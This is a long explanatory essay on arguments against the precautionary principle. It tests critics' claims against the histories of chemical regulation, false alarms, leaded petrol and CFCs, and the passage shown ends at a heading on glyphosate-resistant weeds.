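# How arguments against precaution have fared, from chemicals and nuclear power to AI

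## What precaution means, what its opponents argued, and how to check their predictions

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off acting against it. The principle emerged in German law during the 1970s, and governments have since written it into environmental treaties and European Union law, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2015). Its opponents hold that until someone has shown that a technology causes harm, governments should not restrict it, slow it or make its developers prove it safe. They argued this about industrial chemicals, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology, and made predictions about accidents, bankruptcies and lives lost to delay. Enough time has passed to compare many of those predictions with events, which is useful because people now make much the same arguments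 about artificial intelligence.

### Weak and strong forms

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording, and much of the dispute over it comes from people defending one version while attacking another. Most states have accepted the version in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak form of the principle removes one excuse for inaction but leaves everything else open, including which measure to take and whether any measure is worth its cost.

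In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and produced a stronger wording. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants dropped the requirement that the threatened harm be serious or irreversible. They also moved the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public". In this strong form, a developer must show that a product is safe, and doubt counts against the developer. The statement's last lines, which attract less attention, require an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

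European practice generally follows the weak form of the principle but applies the strong form to certain classes of product. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) made the principle depend on a preliminary scientific evaluation that yields "reasonable grounds for concern". Any measure should then be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen and consistent with what they do in comparable cases. They should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise the measure as data arrive. The Commission added that the right answer is sometimes not to act. Where a product needs approval before sale, the law treats it as dangerous until the company shows otherwise. Elsewhere, regulators may shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make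 this a general rule. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as the exceptions to the ordinary rule that consumers must demonstrate the danger.

### Three arguments against precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the objection from learning its best-known form. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, denied that the accident was an argument for caution. Wildavsky argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that permits no trial without a guarantee against error forbids anything new, because nobody can know beforehand how a new thing will turn out. Early models of any machine are unreliable, and later ones improve because somebody ran the early ones, so fewer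 trials leave more faults hidden. He also argued that proving no harm will occur is very expensive, because the developer must rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Small firms cannot afford this, so activity concentrates in large organisations, and an unforeseen failure then happens everywhere at once.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation (preventing dangers before they appear) and resilience (recovering from them afterwards). The letter treats the choice as a matter of balance. His 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, argues that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but that resilience is usually the better strategy, in large part because rich societies have resources to spare for recovery. *Carrying the Fire*, Hidden Cove's essay on the book, quotes its comparison of two earthquakes of similar size. One killed few people in Los Angeles in 1971, and the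 other killed tens of thousands in Managua the next year.

The argument depends on people being able to notice, survive and correct errors, and the chemicals record contains several errors that don't meet those conditions. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases for refrigerators and spray cans, for decades before anyone proposed, in 1974, how they could destroy the ozone layer. By then they had spread through the whole atmosphere. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a 2001 volume on hazards that regulators had missed, points out that the novelty and persistence of such chemicals were knowable from the start, even though the damage was not. Wildavsky allowed for some such cases, since the 1979 letter accepts guarding against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils, but the letter gives no test for which technologies belong in that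 group.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, raised a logical objection instead. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he called the weak form "unobjectionable and important" and criticized only a strong form, under which any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argued that regulation creates risks too. It can deprive people of a benefit, as when long testing keeps a useful drug from patients. It can push people towards a substitute, as when a country without nuclear power burns coal. It also costs money, which matters because poorer people tend to be less healthy. He concluded that the strong principle therefore forbids every option, whether regulating, not regulating or anything in between.

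Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows why a rule against taking any risk of death would forbid both a looser limit and a stricter one. In the worst case, keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. Tightening it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. That spending could also lead to deaths by lowering people's incomes. Researchers disagree about how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death, and Sunstein cites estimates of $7 million, $15 million and $50 million without endorsing any. On those estimates, spending $200 million a year would lead to about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year.

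This is a good argument against the strong form as Sunstein defines it, but it applies equally to inaction, so it does not justify leaving a technology alone. Anyone who uses it against a particular rule still has to show that the rule does more harm than good, which is a factual claim. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the rest: they dislike losses more than they value gains, trust nature too much, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. *Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) develops the argument at book length but makes an exception for cases, such as climate change, where the worst outcomes are catastrophic and science cannot assign them probabilities. There, Sunstein sees appeal in maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. This position is fairly close to that of advocates of precaution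 on the dangers that worry them most.

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, wanted to replace the precautionary principle altogether. His alternative came out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to extend human life and abilities. *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005), a draft circulated for comment, starts from the freedom to innovate, which it treats as highly valuable and even critical to humanity. More therefore reversed the burden of proof, assigning it "to those who propose restrictive measures", as the climate scientist Curry (2013) quotes the principle in *Proactionary principle*. An early statement in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* adds that regulators must count the opportunities people forgo under a restriction as well as its direct costs.

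More's accounting rule is hard to fault, and the Commission had asked for something similar in 2000. His burden of proof is easier to fault. Sunstein objected that a presumption against risk gives no answer when there are risks on both sides, and More responds by choosing a side. An archived version of *The Proactionary Principle* would have regulators prioritize irreversible harms over temporary ones, but also immediate threats over distant ones and more certain threats over less certain ones. A disaster that is irreversible, distant and uncertain, as one caused by CFCs would have been in 1974, ranks high on the first criterion and low on the other two.

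### Stirling's reply

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, thinks most of this criticism is misdirected. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he says critics pay "scant attention" to the form precaution takes in practice. Principle 15 gives a reason to intervene but does not specify how. Authorities that invoke it may ban a product, but they may also license, label, monitor or contain it, or make its maker liable for damage. Precaution also applies to every option, including doing nothing, so a regulator who examines nuclear power and ignores coal has applied the principle badly. Stirling argues that precaution steers innovation rather than stopping it, since a country that holds back nuclear power or GM crops gives an advantage to renewable energy or to other methods of plant breeding.

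Stirling also responds to the critics' alternative to precaution, ordinary risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its size. Stirling argues that this works when both are known. Often the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, or people disagree about what counts as harm. Sometimes nobody has thought of the outcome at all, as with the ozone hole. An analyst who assigns a probability anyway lacks the knowledge to support it.

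Sunstein's text bears out part of the complaint. In quoting Wingspread as an example of the strong form, Sunstein omits the word "fully" from the phrase about relationships not fully established, and stops before the lines that require a look at alternatives. Those lines require much the same comparison that Sunstein says the principle cannot make. But people do apply the version that critics attack. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, which Sunstein also quotes, activities should not proceed when their possible harms are not fully understood. Pre-market approval routinely puts the burden of proof on the producer. Stirling also concedes that authorities sometimes apply precaution in mistaken or exaggerated ways, and that a fuller appraisal takes more money and time. Only the record of particular disputes can show whether these drawbacks were small or ruinous.

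### The four earlier disputes

The disputes over chemicals ran longest. Doctors and scientists feared slow damage from substances already in wide use, including lead in petrol, asbestos and CFCs. Producers led the opposition. The Ethyl Corporation defended leaded petrol, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted early controls. Governments mostly acted late. They took lead out of petrol over several decades, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to cut the production of CFCs. In 2006, despite protests from the chemical industry and the United States government, the European Union adopted REACH, a law that requires companies to register substances with safety data.

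People worried about nuclear waste and feared a reactor accident that would spread radioactive material over a wide area. Electricity companies, reactor manufacturers and many energy ministries opposed restrictions. Countries chose different policies. Austrians voted in 1978 against opening a finished plant, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, while France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States kept its plants running and tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

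GM crops reached farms in the mid-1990s. The two main kinds are herbicide-tolerant crops, which survive a weedkiller, and Bt crops, which make a protein that kills certain insects. Critics feared harm to people who ate GM crops, to wildlife and to neighbouring fields. Seed companies such as Monsanto, many plant scientists and the United States government opposed special restrictions. American regulators let farmers plant them under existing law. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and then required authorisation and labelling.

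Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, raised fears that very small particles would enter lungs and cells and damage them, perhaps as asbestos fibres had. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium in the early 2000s. Companies and the governments funding the research opposed one, and no major government imposed it. Regulators relied at first on existing chemicals law and voluntary reporting schemes for companies, and the European Union later added specific requirements for some uses.

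### Six claims

Opponents of restriction used many arguments in these disputes, but six recur, and each commits the speaker to something that others can check.

1. Most alarms are false. Regulators who act on early warnings will mostly produce regulatory false positives, that is, rules against risks that later evidence shows did not exist.
2. No harm has been shown. Research that found no injury so far will go on finding none.
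3. An accident is too unlikely to matter. Serious accidents will be as rare, per year of operation, as the engineers have calculated.
4. Rules will ruin the industry or drive it abroad. Costs will come out near the estimates that companies made beforehand, and firms will close or leave.
5. Delay costs lives. People in places that restrict a technology will go without its benefits, or will turn to something more dangerous.
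6. Existing law and voluntary measures are enough. Companies will disclose what they know, and regulators will catch hazards without new powers.

These claims can be right or wrong independently. A rule against a real danger may still ruin an industry, and a rule prompted by a false alarm may cost almost nothing.

### Scoring a past prediction

To score a prediction, one needs to know who made it, when, and in what words. The date matters because new evidence may have made a claim that was reasonable in 1975 indefensible by 1985. The speaker matters because a company's lobbyist and an independent engineer may make the same claim with different knowledge and motives. The wording matters because it determines what would count as a failure. For example, one reactor accident does not refute the claim that accidents are rare, but if the claim states a rate, a count of accidents over thousands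 of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) can show that the rate was too low.

The next step is to check the outcome, which is possible only if someone studied it. British officials reassured the public about BSE, a fatal cattle disease first identified in 1986, by saying there was no evidence that it spread in certain ways. Research into whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did, according to the European Environment Agency. A claim of "no evidence of harm" from a period without studies supports neither side. For costs, the equivalent check compares an estimate made before a rule took effect (ex ante) with a measurement made afterwards (ex post).

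The hardest part of checking a prediction is working out what would have happened if the government had chosen otherwise. The agency's editors asked contributors to the case studies for the costs and benefits of what regulators did or failed to do, and contributors found this question the hardest to answer. Sometimes a neighbouring country made the opposite choice, which allows a rough comparison. Often none did, and the prediction should then be scored "unresolved".

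A feared harm may be absent because precaution worked. If governments phase out a chemical and the predicted damage never occurs, the prediction looks like a false alarm to anyone who forgets the phase-out. Industry predictions of ruin are hard to check for a similar reason. Legislators may soften a bill in response to them, and the mild cost of the softened law is little evidence about a prediction that concerned a stricter one. A fair test needs a place where people did not take the precaution, or a law that passed more or less as its opponents described it.

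The cases people remember are also not a random sample. The largest collection of regulatory histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Its editors chose topics with the help of an advisory board and gave them to authors who had already studied them extensively, often from close involvement. Most of the cases are false negatives, meaning real risks that nobody acted on in time despite warnings. The agency reports that false positives are few by comparison, based on a chapter that examines 88 alleged false alarms, but a collection chosen this way can't show what share of all warnings prove true. Critics of precaution also select their cases, and their favourite examples include slow drug approval and the coal that replaced nuclear power. Neither the agency nor the critics cover warnings that came to nothing and led to no rule, because hardly anyone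 wrote their history. The cases can still show that a claim failed in a particular dispute, and why. Estimating how often such claims fail would require a list of warnings that somebody drew up before the outcomes were known.

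## The claim that most alarms are false

*But is it true?* (Wildavsky, 1995) makes the fullest case for this claim. It examines the best-known American scares about health and the environment, including a weedkiller on cranberries, the sweetener saccharin, the insecticide DDT, the waste dump at Love Canal, asbestos and acid rain. According to the *New York Times Book Review*, the book found that, apart from ozone depletion, claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". Wildavsky called the concluding chapter "Rejecting the precautionary principle".

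A rule is a regulatory false positive only if the danger it addresses does not exist. An unproven danger may still turn out to be real, and a negligible one is real but small. Much of the later dispute is about how to count these two kinds of danger.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume on missed hazards, the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from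 a few books, including Wildavsky's. Hansen and Tickner revised the work for the agency's second volume as *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

They count a case as a regulatory false positive if it meets two conditions. First, a regulator must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. A decision to study the matter further does not count. Second, later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took that phrase from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on whose scale it means 67 to 95 per cent. They did not calculate a percentage for each case. Instead, they read what international panels had concluded, then national agencies if no international review existed, then journal articles. They usually declined to call a case a false positive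 if the experts disagreed.

Hansen and Tickner print their verdict on every case, which gives the following totals.

| Category | What puts a case there | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or people's exposure to it is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, GM organisms |
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or wildlife meet it | 28 | Acid rain, radon in houses |
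| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | 7 | Hair dyes, nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing the risk would raise a different one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | Both parts of the definition hold | 4 | Saccharin |

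The authors classed many of the famous chemical cases as real risks, among them DDT, dioxin, the industrial chemicals PCBs, formaldehyde, the solvent trichloroethylene and the damage to the ozone layer. They left others undecided, such as the plasticiser DEHP, Teflon, and the whole group of chemicals suspected of disrupting hormones. They also left undecided the fear that Bt maize harms monarch butterflies, and GM organisms in general, which they treated as a single entry covering every crop and every kind of harm.

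The alarm about nitrites had a real basis, though it appears in a book of unfounded scares. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the body they can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban in the 1970s, but in 1978 they instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that keeps nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of the first inspections, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

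### What the four mistakes cost

The first of the four was a vaccination campaign against swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had heard of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

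Federal, state and local agencies spent about $125 million on the campaign, and compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. On money alone, the campaign was a reasonable bet if the chance of a similar pandemic was above roughly 6 per cent and vaccination would have prevented all the loss, or above 12 per cent if it would have prevented half. Nobody could have ruled out such odds in March 1976. But officials could have taken a cheaper precaution. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which the advisory committee never properly discussed. A British experiment on six volunteers and an American one on monkeys suggested that the virus was mild.

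Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing it. Later research indicated that the mechanism does not operate in humans, and the government dropped the requirement. Hansen and Tickner give no figure for the cost, but they say the scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Wildavsky had doubted that rodent tests predict human cancer, and in this case his doubt was justified.

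The third mistake concerned food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects in food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no further uses until the early 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that food irradiated with up to a set dose was safe to eat. The delay meant going without the benefits of irradiation. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner say the delay had little effect on consumers, since better hygiene could achieve the same result, but hygiene helps only where companies improve it. They also acknowledge that nobody has produced complete estimates of the costs and benefits.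 Nobody knows how many people fell ill because of the delay.

The last case was southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that damaged the American maize harvest in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and had farmers plant more maize the next year. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather. Hardly anyone has written about the episode, and its cost is unknown.

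Only saccharin and food irradiation involved a restriction on a product or technology, which is what opponents of precaution complain about. In the other two cases, the government promoted a vaccine in one and a larger crop in the other.

### How far the count can be trusted

The definition makes false positives hard to find because scientists can rarely show that a substance is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the WHO's cancer research body, had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Hansen and Tickner therefore require nearly the same proof of safety from anyone who alleges a false alarm as the strong precautionary principle requires from a developer, and they treat doubt as a reason to reject the allegation.

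Critics have also questioned the 28 real risks. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox argued that in some cases they had mistaken a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption for a true value, or a statistical association for a proven cause. For example, they had treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Cox wrote that such loose criteria could explain why they found so few false positives.

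Wildavsky held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage but that acid rain had harmed sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner are correct that the risk was real, and Wildavsky was partly correct about its extent. Showing that a risk was real does not show that it was as large as people feared or that a rule against it was worth the cost.

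The 32 undecided cases matter most, because they could reverse the result. The authors accepted 4 false positives and 28 real risks, so one in eight of the cases they settled was a false positive. If all 32 undecided dangers proved imaginary, and each had led to a rule, there would be 36 false positives against 28 real risks. That assumption is extreme, because some of these fears, such as that nightlights cause leukaemia, are unlikely to have led to any rule.

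Later evidence has settled at least one of them fairly well. When Hansen and Tickner assessed mobile phones, most reviews had found no danger from less than ten years of use, but a few small studies suggested slightly more brain tumours after longer use. In 2024, researchers commissioned by the WHO to review the human studies concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten years or more. The alarm therefore looks false. It might still not count as a regulatory false positive, because the official responses that Hansen and Tickner describe were mostly advice and further research. Where a government did no more than that, the case belongs with the unregulated alarms.

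Bovine somatotropin (bST), a hormone that makes cows give more milk, is a better candidate for a fifth false positive. *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso's 2014 summary of a book of the same name, reports that the FDA and the WHO found milk and meat from treated cows safe to eat, but that Europe's ban also rested on possible harm to the animals. Hansen and Tickner handled a similar complication with irradiation, where risks to workers remained unsettled, by judging only the risk to consumers, but they did not do the same for bST.

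In an article on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, called the verdict on GM crops a "knee-jerk reaction" and argued that a scare can do harm even when it leads to no regulation. Its example was the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which it wrongly listed among the undecided cases. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small 1998 study suggested a link with autism, which much larger studies then failed to find. This supports the claim that many alarms are false, but it isn't evidence against precautionary regulation, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout.

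### How many warnings prove true

All 88 cases came from people who had already called them false alarms, so the study cannot show what share of all warnings are false. Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) came closer to measuring that share. It used a list of public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had published in 1977. Because Lawless had chosen the cases a generation earlier, Mazur could not pick them to suit the outcome. According to a review in *Resources*, 18 of 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not.

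More than half the alarms on this list were true, but 31 cases are too few to establish a rate, and the list leaves out warnings that never became public controversies. Mazur was also more willing than Hansen and Tickner to treat a question as settled. He counted the cranberry scare as a false alarm and found no support for the idea that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, while they left both questions undecided.

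Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and when no other scares were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. The exceptions included the biologist Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, which was valid even though she worked outside any research institution and published it soon after other scares.

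### Whether more precaution would mean more false alarms

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future. That goes further than their evidence. One explanation Hansen and Tickner offer for the low count of false positives is that regulators already try hard to avoid them, and miss real dangers as a result. If so, the count is low because regulators waited for fairly strong evidence. A government that acted on weaker evidence should expect more false positives, even if it also prevented more harm.

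Comparing Europe with the United States provides a partial test, since the European Union wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and the United States never formally adopted it. The political scientist David Vogel argued that Europe overtook the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and three co-editors disputed this in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). Its statistical chapter builds on *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), by Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, who thought earlier comparisons relied too much on a few famous disputes. They gathered 2,878 risks from published lists and drew 100 at random. For each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, they recorded +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 for a tie.

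The average over the whole period was close to zero. Europe became relatively stricter, but the average rose by only 0.06 or 0.12 between the first five years and the last five, depending on whether the researchers gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. A complete switch from stricter American to stricter European rules on three to six of the 100 risks would have raised the average by the same amount. Hammitt and colleagues found such a switch for five risks.

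These figures are evidence against the prediction that a government which adopts the principle will regulate everything, but weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The researchers compared the rules governments enacted without checking enforcement. They scored a tie when they lacked information, and gave snowboarding the same weight as air pollution. Europe became stricter on GM food, toxic chemicals and climate change, which matter far more to this dispute than most of the 100 risks.

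They also did not ask which rules were justified. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to reviewers of the book, calls the work mainly descriptive. Both sides could be equally strict and still regulate too much, or too little. One of the book's case studies can be checked against later evidence. The FDA barred people from giving blood if they had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, in case they carried the human form of BSE, although no study had shown that blood could transmit it. In 2004 British doctors reported a patient who had probably caught the disease from a transfusion.

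## The claim that no harm has been shown, tested on leaded petrol, CFCs and GM crops

When the FDA turned those blood donors away, a critic could truthfully have said that nobody had shown any harm. Defenders of a technology often say the same, and they are usually right at the time. If they make a mistake, it is in concluding that the technology is therefore safe enough.

Inferring that a product is safe because no harm has been shown is sound if a serious harm would have appeared by now and someone was looking in a way that could find it. Suppose people initially put the probability that a product is seriously harmful at p, and researchers then run a study that would detect the harm, if it exists, with probability d. If they find nothing, the probability of harm falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Starting from 30 per cent, it falls to about 4 per cent if the study had a 90 per cent chance of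 detecting the harm, but only to about 28 per cent if the study had a 10 per cent chance. If nobody looked, d is zero and the probability stays at 30 per cent.

What counts as "safe enough" also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A 4 per cent chance of harm may be tolerable for a sweetener, which shops can stop selling within weeks, but not for a gas that stays in the atmosphere for a century.

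### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stops engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. Doctors had long known that lead is a poison. In October 1924 five men who worked with the concentrated additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations, and more than 30 others fell ill. New York City banned leaded petrol, Ethyl suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington in May 1925.

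Nobody at the conference denied the deaths, but people disagreed about whether the public would be harmed by breathing the much smaller amounts of lead in exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised Ethyl, argued that nobody should throw away such a useful material because of opinions. He said the company would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual danger. The environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu later called this position "show me the data". It puts the whole burden of proof on critics, which is the reverse of the Wingspread rule.

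Kehoe's rule would have been defensible if somebody independent had kept looking for harm. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee had only about seven months, and it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease that would be harder to recognise. It asked the government to continue the research as more people used the fuel. The US Public Health Service never continued it, and in 1959 expressed regret that it had not.

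Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, did the research instead. He also ran the University of Cincinnati's Kettering Laboratory, which was financed by Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont and produced most American research on leaded petrol until the 1960s. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from cars and factories. He concluded that lead is a natural part of the body and does no harm below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so he had no unexposed group for comparison. He also looked for recognisable poisoning, mostly in healthy adult men, and these methods had almost no chance of detecting most of the damage, which turned out to be the loss of a few IQ points in children.

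Outsiders found the problem. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe had mistaken a typical level for a natural one. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests, although none had symptoms of poisoning. The phase-out then provided the comparison that Kehoe had lacked, as the average amount of lead in people's blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980 while American refineries used less of it.

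Ethyl did not act on Kehoe's promise. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered reductions in 1973, the company sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that a significant risk was enough. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. They had to infer blood lead levels before 1976 from petrol consumption, and their total includes the effects of lead from paint and pipes, so the share due to petrol is uncertain, though still very large. Jacqueline McGlade, then head of the European Environment Agency, wrote in 2013 that "misplaced certainty about the absence of harm" had repeatedly delayed preventive action.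 Leaded petrol is one of the clearest examples.

### CFCs

With CFCs there was no measured harm to find when the warning came. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a prediction. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere over many years. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

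Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland also pointed out that the CFCs already in the air would go on doing damage for decades after production stopped. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, issued its first global statement on the risk a year later (WMO, 2025).

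DuPont's answer was much like Kehoe's. The company told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements the next year. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. The alliance argued that the theory was unproven, that nobody had measured a loss of ozone, and that there was time to wait for better science.

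For some years the science seemed increasingly to support the alliance's position. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. Later committees lowered the forecast to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Someone who followed the official estimates could reasonably have become less worried.

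Then in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds above the poles. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Researchers looking in good faith with good instruments had nearly missed the loss.

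The alliance and DuPont accepted limits on the growth of CFC production in 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Yet in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA, the American space agency, reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont then kept its promise by announcing, 14 years after the first warning, that it would phase out production.

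The alliance's statement that nobody had measured an ozone loss was accurate until 1985, but it was almost no evidence of safety, because the theory predicted that the gases would act slowly and they were still accumulating. Waiting for a measurable loss meant accepting several more decades of loss. In a 2009 simulation of a world without controls, the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues found that CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

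Scientists working for the United Nations assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept their current policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

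The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year is still poor evidence of the trend or of whether CFCs do harm. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

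The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that companies use as raw material for other chemicals, because its negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. That assumption has also proved wrong. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Scientists detected the emissions because they were still measuring the air. WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Such emissions may therefore become harder to detect.

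### Weeds that survive glyphosate

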